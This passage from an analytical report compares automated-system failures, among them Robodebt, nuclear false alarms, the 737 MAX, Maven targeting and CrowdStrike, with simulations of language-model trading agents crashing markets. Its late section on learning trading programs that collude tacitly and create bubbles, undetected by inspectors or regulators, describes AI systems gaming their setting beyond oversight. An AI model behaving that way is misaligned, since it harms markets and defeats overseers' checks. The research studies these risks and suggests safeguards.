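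Gilman finds that the systems used inaccurate data or faulty code, explained little to the people they accused, and gave them few real chances to object. Governments made people prove their innocence and then obscured the problems. None of these failures depends on generality. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, so a program doesn't need to learn from data to cause harm on this scale.

Robodebt and MiDAS were more tightly coupled because they put the burden of proof on individuals. If an agency has to prove a debt, a letter sent to an old address does no harm until somebody finds evidence. Under these systems, an unanswered message could automatically become a debt or a finding of fraud, and collection could follow with little warning. In 2017 Felicity Button's bank card was declined at her baby's medical appointment because a debt collector had taken A$11,571 from her account for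 a Robodebt claim.

Gilman chose well-known failures, so the comparison, like the market investigations, is better evidence of why the harm grew so large than of how often such systems fail.

Machine speed only partly explains why Robodebt did so much harm. People had weeks to reply to its letters, whereas the worst market failures unfolded in minutes. Robodebt was so harmful because its errors continued for years, and at 20,000 letters a week, each extra month meant about 87,000 more letters. Officials had warnings before the launch and faced loud public criticism within months of the full rollout in September 2016, but they kept using income averaging for almost three more years.

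An earlier alarm would therefore have achieved little unless someone had the power and the will to act on it. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, but the recommendation does not mention a power to halt them.

Agencies also had less reason to fix the errors quickly, since the errors could bring in money. The penalties Michigan collected rose from $3 million to $69 million a year. Australian ministers were counting on Robodebt for budget savings. The people who paid for the errors were scattered, and each saw only their own case. Glenn suggested that the department received few complaints partly because its staff resolved many disputes through reassessment without recording them as complaints. Correcting individual errors in this way can hide the fault that produced them.

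Even an order to stop a system may not stop it completely. SBS News describes another Australian system, which kept cancelling job seekers' payments automatically after a 2022 law required officials to consider each person's circumstances first. The cancellations affected 964 people before the head of the department paused them, and another 45 afterwards.

Delay also makes harm harder to reverse. If an agency refunds a false debt within a week, the error may do little lasting damage. A refund several years later cannot undo a bankruptcy or return the time a child spent in foster care.

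### What manual processing would have changed

Many researchers blame law and administration for Robodebt and treat the software as a tool that carried out a bad policy. Whiteford argues that the policy itself was at fault, because the supposed overpayments were never overpayments and the law required the government to prove a debt. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, call the bureaucratic process "malign". Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, surveys the research and finds broad agreement about the harm, but less agreement on how much law, bureaucracy and technology each contributed.

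These critics are right that the software mostly did what officials wanted. To judge whether it still mattered, we can compare it with staff applying the same policy by hand. The department came close to testing this for a year from July 2015, while it was building the online system. Its staff stopped asking employers for records and averaged the income of people who did not respond. They investigated 100,000 discrepancies, five times the old annual number. The forecast for the following year, when the online system took over, was almost eight times as many.

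If staff had continued at 100,000 cases a year until November 2019, they would have handled about 440,000. Around 70% of reviews in the 2015 pilot produced a debt, which suggests roughly 300,000 debts, compared with the 794,000 that the scheme raised. The estimate is crude, because the department could have hired more people and later cases might have been different. It suggests that the policy would have done enormous harm even without the software, and that automation more than doubled the number of debts.

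With the old method and staffing, the department would have reviewed only about 88,000 cases in the same period, and staff would have sought payroll records before averaging anyone's income. Removing that step caused much of the damage, but it also made full automation practical, because software could not easily phone an employer about a missing payslip.

A bad rule can affect many people without a scheme like Robodebt. In another unlawful practice, from 1991 to 2020, the Australian government sometimes split income evenly across two or more fortnights when it was unclear when a person had earned it. SBS News reports an official estimate that this may have affected 5.5 million debts held by about three million people, worth A$4.4 billion in total. Computers may have done some of this work, so the case is not a clean test of manual processing. The Ombudsman found that officials had genuinely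 misunderstood the law, so the case shows that correction can be slow even without the deception that protected Robodebt.

Staff can notice mistakes that software repeats, but this helps only if managers listen. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns about the new process in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The Attorney-General's Department records the Royal Commission's finding that the head failed to engage with her concerns. In 2017, the minister restored a manual step before the system could average anyone's income. The scheme continued for more than two years after that, and the manual step could do little to make the results lawful because staff still had to apply an unlawful rule.

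The formula was simple arithmetic, and the danger became clear from how it was used. Risk under EU rules also depends on use, and some decisions about public benefits are classed as high-risk. A general-purpose system with the same instructions would have produced the same false debts. The number of people at risk was much easier to predict, since the original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments.

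## Specialised systems in weapons, aircraft, biology and shared software

Robodebt did so much harm because it repeated one error hundreds of thousands of times. A system connected to weapons or aircraft can cause a disaster with a single error, even if it normally affects few people. Hazard may therefore predict the worst cases better than generality, scale, coupling or speed. Missile-warning computers are a good test of this because they were extremely narrow and existed in only a few places, yet informed decisions about nuclear war.

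### Nuclear false alarms

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the US and Canada, combines data from satellites and radars and sends warnings to other command posts. On 9 November 1979, its displays showed a mass Soviet attack because a simulated attack meant for testing had entered the live system. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles.

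Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the 1979 false alarm to President Carter in a declassified memo in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because they also received some data directly from the sensors. Brown says that officers ruled out an attack in less than six minutes, while *November 9, 1979*, an Air Force history page, gives the time as eight minutes.

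*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighter planes took off in the meantime, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. It quotes the former defense secretary Robert Gates, who wrote that a president had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. The officers' check, which was meant to inform that decision, took about as long.

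The next serious failure came from a chip that cost less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In 1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the events of 3 June from records that partly conflict:

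| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC orders bomber crews to board and start their engines |
| 02:29 | The display has cleared, and crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 02:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:39 | A Pentagon officer convenes a conference of the command posts |
| 02:40 | NORAD judges the data false |
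| 02:49 | The Pentagon officer calls a higher-level conference |
| 02:51 | An airborne command post takes off in the Pacific |
| 02:58 | SAC ends its alert |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) for the Armed Services Committee, found that staff had three reasons to distrust the warnings: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. When SAC telephoned NORAD, staff there said they had no sign of an attack. But they could not explain SAC's display, because NORAD could not see what it was transmitting.

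The bomber crews started their engines because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of an attack. After the incident, SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data.

Podvig is more critical of the human part of the system. The conference lasted another 17 minutes after NORAD had judged the data false, and he finds no good reason why the officers raised the conference to a higher level. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault by running its equipment in the same configuration, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Podvig concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little, since people follow checklists and give weight to whatever is on the screen. He suggests that a sophisticated AI assessment might be harder to dismiss than a display of random numbers, particularly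 if NORAD did not know how the AI had produced it.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported one American missile launch, then four more. The likely cause was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. High clouds above the base could then have reflected sunlight at the satellite, producing a glare like that of rocket engines.

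Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the control centre, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Chatham House, a London research institute, estimates that there were 8 to 15 minutes for checks. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made Petrov suspicious because he did not think a rating that high was plausible in such conditions. No radar had confirmed the launches, and he did not believe that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He reported a false alarm, though he later put his odds of being right at about 50%.

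| Date | Fault | What the display showed | Who stopped the escalation | Time involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test data in the live system | A mass attack | Officers who checked the sensors | 6 to 8 minutes to rule out an attack |
| June 1980 | Faulty chip | From 2 to 2,020 missiles | Officers at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon | 33 minutes until the alert ended |
| September 1983 | Probably sunlight on clouds | 5 missiles | Petrov | 8 to 15 minutes for checks |

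In all three cases, people checked the warning against evidence that did not share its fault. Soviet engineers later applied the same principle to their satellites by adding one that viewed the American bases from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not cause a false warning from both angles at once.

### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater flatly deny that the 1980 alarms brought the United States close to nuclear war. Having crews board the bombers protected the planes from a possible attack, and senior leaders would still have had to take many more steps to send them on a mission. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Both statements could be true, since a crisis is much less serious than a war.

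The conference records support the senators. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four events led to the next level, a threat assessment conference. The highest-level conference, which would have included the president, had never been held. Staff sorted false indications from possible real ones every day, and almost all the false ones went no further.

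The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, objects that officers might have launched the bombers if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Soviet warning systems could then have detected the bombers' alert. When journalists asked whether this might start a chain reaction, an American official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

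The danger in 1983 is also uncertain. Chatham House thinks the alarm could easily have led to retaliation, but adds that Soviet forces were believed to plan to launch only once an attack was under way. If Petrov had confirmed the warning, his superiors might have issued a preliminary command that made a launch order possible. They would probably still have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before firing.

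Sagan regards the American alarms as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. GAO considers the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, and the first one supports that view. In that failure, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was refused for lack of funds. It got a separate test centre after the failure.

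### The Boeing 737 MAX

The warning computers could only mislead the people who decided what to do. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS moved part of the aircraft's tail directly. Boeing designed it to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The plane had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 activated MCAS more than 20 times. The pilots kept pulling the nose back up, but the plane crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading activated MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed after six minutes, killing 157 people. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on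 Transportation and Infrastructure.

The Lion Air plane had almost the same problem the day before it crashed. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the tail controls. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know that flipping them had worked.

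Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, which the Los Angeles Times (2019) summarises as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. The investigators also criticised the assumptions about how crews would respond. Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would react within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, but the Lion Air crew, who had not been told that MCAS existed, took longer.

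Investigators disagree more about the second crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The House staff point out that the captain had more than 5,500 hours of experience on 737s.

A system that can't cause harm without a person's approval is safer than one that causes harm unless a person intervenes, even if both have a human in the loop. In 1980, a confused officer could avoid a catastrophe by waiting, but waiting could not save a confused pilot on the 737 MAX because MCAS would push the nose down again.

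Earlier 737s carried about as many people at the same heights and speeds but had a much better safety record, so hazard alone cannot explain these crashes. The MAX was more dangerous because one bad sensor reading could move the tail directly. Hazard determined how many people a failure could kill, while this coupling and the short time to respond made a fatal failure more likely.

### Maven in the Iran war

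Military targeting is very hazardous and involves many more decisions than a nuclear warning centre faces. Maven is a targeting system that the software company Palantir supplies to the US military. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

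The cause of that strike is still disputed. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The pace does not settle the question either. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but seven officers working at any one time could check them all if each check took ten minutes. Investigators would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent, and whether they had any information that did not come through Maven, since an officer who checks a target against the same outdated record will repeat its error.

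Maven also reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026). The case is therefore not yet evidence that general-purpose models are more dangerous than narrow ones. Claude may have made no difference if the school was on a target list before any model processed it, but its role could have been decisive if it summarised the intelligence and left out a warning.

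### Biological design models

A biological design model learns from data such as protein or DNA sequences and proposes new sequences. Researchers use these models to develop medicines, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. In the worst case, this could cause an epidemic, so these models are an obvious example of how a specialised system might be dangerous.

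Expert reviews have found reasons for concern but also large practical obstacles. The US National Academies (2025) concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that no available tool could design an entirely new virus and that producing anything a model proposes still requires laboratory work. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University qualified the first conclusion when they reported that AI had designed working viruses that infect only bacteria. Most of the designs failed, and an expert team had to build and test them, which supports the Academies' point about laboratory work.

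Specialised AI tools for biology vary widely in how dangerous they are. The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, assessed 57 of them and put 13 in its highest category of concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open for anyone to download. A regulator that gave all 57 tools the same priority would spend most of its time on the 44 in lower categories.

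General-purpose models could change who is able to use these tools, because a chatbot can explain unfamiliar software, help to run it and interpret the results. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. This is weaker than evidence that the models do provide such help, but it does show that companies could not rely on novices' lack of expertise to protect the public.

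Suppose 1,000 specialists can use a dangerous tool, and a general-purpose assistant gives the same ability to 1% of a million other people. The number of capable users rises to 11,000. If the same fraction of each group is malicious, the number of potential attackers also rises elevenfold. The increase would be smaller if the newcomers still lacked materials and laboratory skill.

### The CrowdStrike update

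A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike is an opposite case, with enormous scale but a much smaller hazard. The update, sent on 19 July 2024 to computers running the company's software, made the program look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. Because the program ran at the deepest level of Windows, its failure crashed the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that this happened on about 8.5 million machines.

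CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers that had already crashed. Many of them crashed again each time they restarted, and technicians had to fix them one at a time. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for matching crews to flights could not catch up. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

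This was mostly a correlated failure, because all the computers received the same file from the same supplier. Sending the update to a small group first would probably have revealed the fault before it reached the rest. CrowdStrike had tested the file with a checking program, but that program was also faulty.

The hazard was limited partly because the computers stopped working, whereas MCAS kept acting on false information. A check-in computer that shuts down delays passengers, but hospitals also lost computers and had to postpone some treatment. If the same update had disabled life-support equipment, 78 minutes would have been far too long. An assessor therefore cannot infer the hazard from the software alone and has to find out what each customer uses it for.

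### What hazard adds to a ranking

| System | Scale | Recorded harm | Plausible worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-warning computers | A few command posts | Alerts, with no known deaths | Nuclear war |
| MCAS | Fewer than 400 planes in service | 346 deaths | More crashes, each killing everyone on board |
| Maven | Over 1,000 targets in a day | About 120 children killed in one strike, with the software's role disputed | Many more mistaken strikes |
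| CrowdStrike's update | 8.5 million computers | Billions of dollars in losses, cancelled flights and delayed treatment | A long failure of essential services |

CrowdStrike's update affected more than 20,000 times as many machines as there were MAX planes in service, but crashes of the planes killed far more people. A few narrow systems that inform decisions about nuclear weapons could do more harm than either in the worst case. Ranking the three by number of machines would put CrowdStrike's update first, and generality could not explain their order of harm, since all three are specialised.

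Ranking by expected harm is much harder, because the worst nuclear outcome has never occurred. Suppose the probability of an accidental nuclear war is the same every year and each year is independent. The highest annual probability, p, that is still reasonably consistent with 47 years of peace since 1979 satisfies

$$(1-p)^{47}=0.05$$

This gives an upper limit for p of about 6%, because at any higher value there would have been less than a 5% chance of getting through the whole period without a war. The record is also consistent with a p of one in a million.

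If such a war killed 100 million people, the expected number of deaths would be 6 million a year at the higher probability and 100 a year at the lower one. The expected number would equal the death toll of the two MAX crashes if the annual probability were about 1 in 290,000. We therefore cannot tell from the false alarms whether missile-warning systems have a higher expected harm than a badly designed airliner. The calculation also leaves out changes in political tension, and people could carry it out only in a world that had avoided the war.

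Ranking by hazard alone is also too broad. It would give high priority to every component connected to nuclear forces, from the warning satellites to the chip that replaced zeros with 2s. An inspector would still have to ask which faults could reach a decision-maker and what independent evidence that person would have. Even the hazard of a general-purpose model is hard to specify in advance, because a customer can connect the same model to a calendar or a weapons system.

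People were part of every safeguard in the nuclear cases, so the record cannot show how safe the machines would have been without them. The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter that relied on people much less. According to the National Security Archive, a few officers in a bunker could have sent launch orders to the remaining missiles if nuclear weapons had exploded and leaders could not be reached. Petrov's judgement is not evidence that such a system would be safe, because far fewer people would have had the chance to doubt the computer.

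## Experiments with trading agents and shared models

In a simulation, researchers can change one property of a system and keep the rest fixed, whereas they can't rerun the Flash Crash with half as many trading programs or Petrov's shift with a different officer. Several groups have recently run such simulations with language models to find out whether general-purpose systems fail together, and what happens to a market when they do.

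### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models make the same errors, using data from two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

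Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so when two models guessing at random are both wrong, they would give the same answer a third of the time. The real models did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so chance agreement is about 13%, and the models agreed 42% of the time.

Models from the same developer had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. On Helm, agreement was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, while a shared developer added only 2 points. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, compared with 7 for a shared developer and 8 for a shared basic design.

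Part of this pattern might come from the tests. Accurate models get the easy questions right, so a larger share of the questions they miss probably have a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Tempting wrong answers can cause real failures outside the test too, but a mistake in the key would only make good models look as if they were failing together.

Shared errors make voting between models less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

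Using one model to check another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers they shared with it counted as correct.

### Correlation in trading decisions

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern extends from exam questions to trades. They gave seven models the same 64 scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the answers. They then removed the part of each model's trading that the price gap could explain and measured how closely the rest moved together for each of the 21 pairs of models.

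Pairs of models with higher general capability scores were more strongly correlated. A regression on the pair's average capability and whether the two models shared a provider explained 47.5% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by Elo ratings, which come from people's votes between chatbot answers. It explained 58% using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, instead. Sharing a provider had no significant effect.

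Seven models are a small sample, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could have a large influence on the results. At most four pairs shared a provider. The study could therefore easily have missed the provider effect that Kim and colleagues found in their much larger data.

The correlated part of the trading was also not necessarily error. All the models received the same trends and analysts' views, and the more capable ones may have used that information more consistently. The capability scores average skill over many subjects, so they do not separate breadth from skill. We cannot tell from them whether an equally skilled but narrow trading model's trades would have been less correlated with those of its rivals.

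Ross and colleagues estimate that averaging an unlimited number of these models would reduce the variance of the unexplained trading only from 0.021 to 0.010. As with the benefit offices, the remaining variance is the correlation between models multiplied by the variance of a single model. If greater capability makes each model's errors smaller but more alike, the first change would therefore lower the remaining variance and the second would raise it.

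Suppose an upgrade cuts the variance of every model's errors from 100 to 60 but raises the correlation between those errors from 0.3 to 0.6. The variance that averaging cannot remove grows from 30 to 36, even though every model has improved. If the correlation had risen only to 0.4, it would have fallen to 24. The study reports how correlation changes with capability but not how variance does, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger in practice.

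### Why firms adopt a shared program anyway

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They proved that it can make society worse off even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each decision-maker used before.

A simplified hiring example shows how. Two firms hire in random order from a pool that contains one outstanding candidate. A firm's own recruiter identifies that candidate 50% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter. A program that both firms could buy identifies the candidate 70% of the time, but if it misses the candidate for one firm, it misses for both. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

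| | Other firm uses its own recruiter | Other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Firm uses the program | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the program whatever the other firm does, so both buy it. Each firm's chance of hiring the candidate then falls from 37.5% to 35%, and the chance that either firm does falls from 75% to 70%. Neither firm can fix this alone, because going back to its own recruiter would lower its chance further.

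Kim and colleagues looked for such effects with real CVs and job descriptions. In their simulation, 20 firms rank applicants for the same job, and each interviews its top quarter. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people and exclude the other 75%.

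Careful independent recruiters might have rejected some of those applicants too, because they were unsuitable. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work suggesting that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, since the people who get offers have more choice and firms still hire about as many workers. A shared model harms the people it misjudges, because they cannot get a second opinion by applying elsewhere.

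### A market of language models

The hiring simulation makes each decision once. In a market, one trader's order changes the price the next trader sees, so shared errors can build on each other.

Ross and colleagues simulated trading in one share over 100 rounds. The share's true value starts at $100, rises to $120 a third of the way through and falls to $90 after two-thirds. Traders run by a language model receive recent prices, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the true value. They trade alongside "noise traders", which buy and sell at random. Tracking error is the average distance between the market price and the true value.

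As language models replaced noise traders, tracking error fell steadily for all three models in the experiment. This was an easy test, since the models had an estimate of the true value and the noise traders had no information. The least capable model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, did best. With no noise traders left, its error was about 1.33, compared with 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini placed the largest orders when the price was wrong, which corrected the price faster.

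The researchers then gave every trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the estimate of true value was 25–30% too high. This time the error grew as language models joined the market, reaching five to seven times the level in a market of noise traders alone. Depending on the model, only 42% to 68% of orders moved the price towards the true value, compared with all orders under neutral commentary.

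The market experiment was small, with each condition repeated five times in the first part and three times in the second. The researchers used small or mid-sized models well behind the strongest available. Each market contained copies of only one model, so the runs do not show how correlation between different models would affect prices. Every trader also read the same commentary, so the damage could have come more from the shared information than from the shared model. Giving each trader different commentary would help separate the two.

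### One false headline

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) ran a larger experiment. They first measured how three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, would trade a holding of 300 shares in 324 decisions each. After a fake headline about the company, Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, nearly always the whole holding. Without a headline, Luna did not react to price changes, but DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases if the price had just fallen 6% and the holding was already at a loss.

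They then simulated an hour of trading with up to 800 agents that followed these measured probabilities, and ran each setting 50 times. They counted a crash whenever the price fell at least 5% below the true value. When the agents followed DeepSeek's behaviour, the headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200 and 100% with 300 or more. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, whichever model's behaviour the agents followed.

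The speed of the selling explains much of this. In the same market, a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. The 400 agents together owned 120,000 shares, but each made a decision every four minutes, so most of their orders arrived within four minutes of the headline and the price fell by about 9.6%. The same difference between a slow and a fast sale appeared in the real Flash Crash.

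Agents could also make a price fall worse without anyone deceiving them. Wang and Saxena simulated a 9.2% fall, about the size of the one in 2010, that the agents did not cause. It deepened to 17.3% when 400 DeepSeek agents sold as prices dropped, and to 35.9% when those agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes. Gemini agents made the fall only slightly worse, and Luna agents had no effect.

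The table shows what different safeguards did in a market with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | Average deepest fall after the headline | Average deepest fall in the 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| The trading pause that US exchanges use | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| A second source before acting on news | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
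| Automatic halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 9.2% |

The hard limits cap each agent's holding and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. The automatic halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Both work outside the language model, so they do not depend on its judgement. With the hard limits alone, 6% of the headline runs still crashed, because agents sold before they had lost anything. Adding the halt prevented every crash the agents had caused and kept them from deepening the one crash that had another cause.

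The exchange pause never started in the main runs because it compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and that average fell along with the price. Wang and Saxena also tested a limit that made agents sell after a 3% loss instead of just stopping. This design was worse than having no limit because each wave of sales pushed other agents past their own limits, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

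The halt also stopped trading unnecessarily, about 0.6 times per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with Gemini agents.

Most of these runs used a table of probabilities in place of the language models. The results were nearly the same in a check where Luna made more than 10,000 live decisions. A simple program with the rule "sell everything on bad news" would therefore have caused the same crash. Generality makes a language model attractive for this job because it lets the model understand any headline, but the crash required only that enough participants sell everything at about the same time.

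### Whether variety helps

To test whether using different models would help, Wang and Saxena divided the agents equally among their three models. The fake headline still crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in all runs with 400, because all three models tended to sell on bad news. Mixing the models helped more in the 2010-sized crash, where the fall deepened to 12.8% instead of 17.3%, because Luna did not sell in response to falling prices.

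Varying the timing was more effective after the headline. When each agent had its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs. But 600 agents still crashed it in 97% of runs, so staggered timing raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash but did not eliminate the risk.

Kohli (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, using a model of AI wealth managers calibrated to 33 years of US stock returns. Kohli calculated that, with AI providers' current market shares, millions of clients would hold views about as varied as those of two independent investors. Even perfect diversity among providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

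Yet spreading clients across more providers changed the worst market-wide losses by just 0.2%. Those losses came mainly from automatic rules that sold when volatility or losses rose. The worst losses were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large with agents that checked risk daily as with an older kind of automated adviser, which acted on the same views but reviewed each client every 21 trading days. Combining varied rules, trades spread over several days and a limit on total participation cut the worst losses by 63%.

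However, shared views had little chance of causing a market-wide fall in Kohli's model, because its agents keep a target share of each client's money in the market and use their views only for small adjustments between investments. Wang and Saxena's agents could sell everything because of a headline. Which model is more realistic depends on how much authority firms give their agents.

### Narrow programs that learn to collude

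In those experiments, agents acted alike because they shared a model, a source of news or a rule. Trading programs can also learn to coordinate from experience. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), the economist Itay Goldstein summarises two studies of this that he did with Winston Dou and Yan Ji.

The first study, Dou, Goldstein and Ji's *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tests trading programs that are about as narrow as a learning system can be. Each program keeps a table of the profit it expects from every possible trade in every market condition, and updates the table after each trade. It cannot read news or send messages. In the study, the programs still earned higher profits than they would have made by competing, without any agreement between them.

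When random trading was low, each program learned to trade cautiously, because a large trade would move the price past a threshold and the others would respond aggressively, leaving everyone with less profit. When random trading was high, the programs became cautious because a few unlucky results led them to avoid aggressive trades that would have paid well on average. Goldstein calls the first case "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices contained less information and it became harder to trade without moving them. The programs did not collude when random trading was moderate.

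The second study gave the programs the ability to plan ahead. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, reports that when trend-following was strong, the programs learned to create bubbles and profit from investors who follow price trends. In Carlsmith's terms, these programs plan but lack strategic awareness, since they have no information about the world beyond the market.

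These results weaken the argument that surprising behaviour mainly comes from general systems. Nobody programmed the collusion, and neither an inspector testing one program alone nor a regulator looking for messages or an intention to collude would have found it. However, the programs needed a lot of repeated trading in a stable simulated market, and real markets may change too often for them to learn the same strategies.

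### One agent for everyone or one each

A monoculture has disadvantages, but many separate agents can also cause problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios where several people had to share something limited. Depending on the scenario, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers competed to get code changes approved before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, or a group had to place a joint order or booking.

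Either one agent served everyone, or each person had an agent that could message the others. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting | Measure | One shared agent | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Code changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

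In the group orders, one person made a specific request, such as only a side dish. The shared agent fulfilled it about twice as often as the separate agents.

The separate agents failed for different reasons in different settings. With the computing budget, more agents did nothing as the group grew. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent the request, but in about a third to a half of cases it placed the order before the request had reached its working text.

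Simple changes fixed much of this. Paliskara and colleagues reran group orders that had failed. When the software blocked an agent from paying until it had read its messages, Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of the reruns, compared with 46% when nothing changed. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate agents' success rate to 95%, higher than the shared agent's rate without those instructions.

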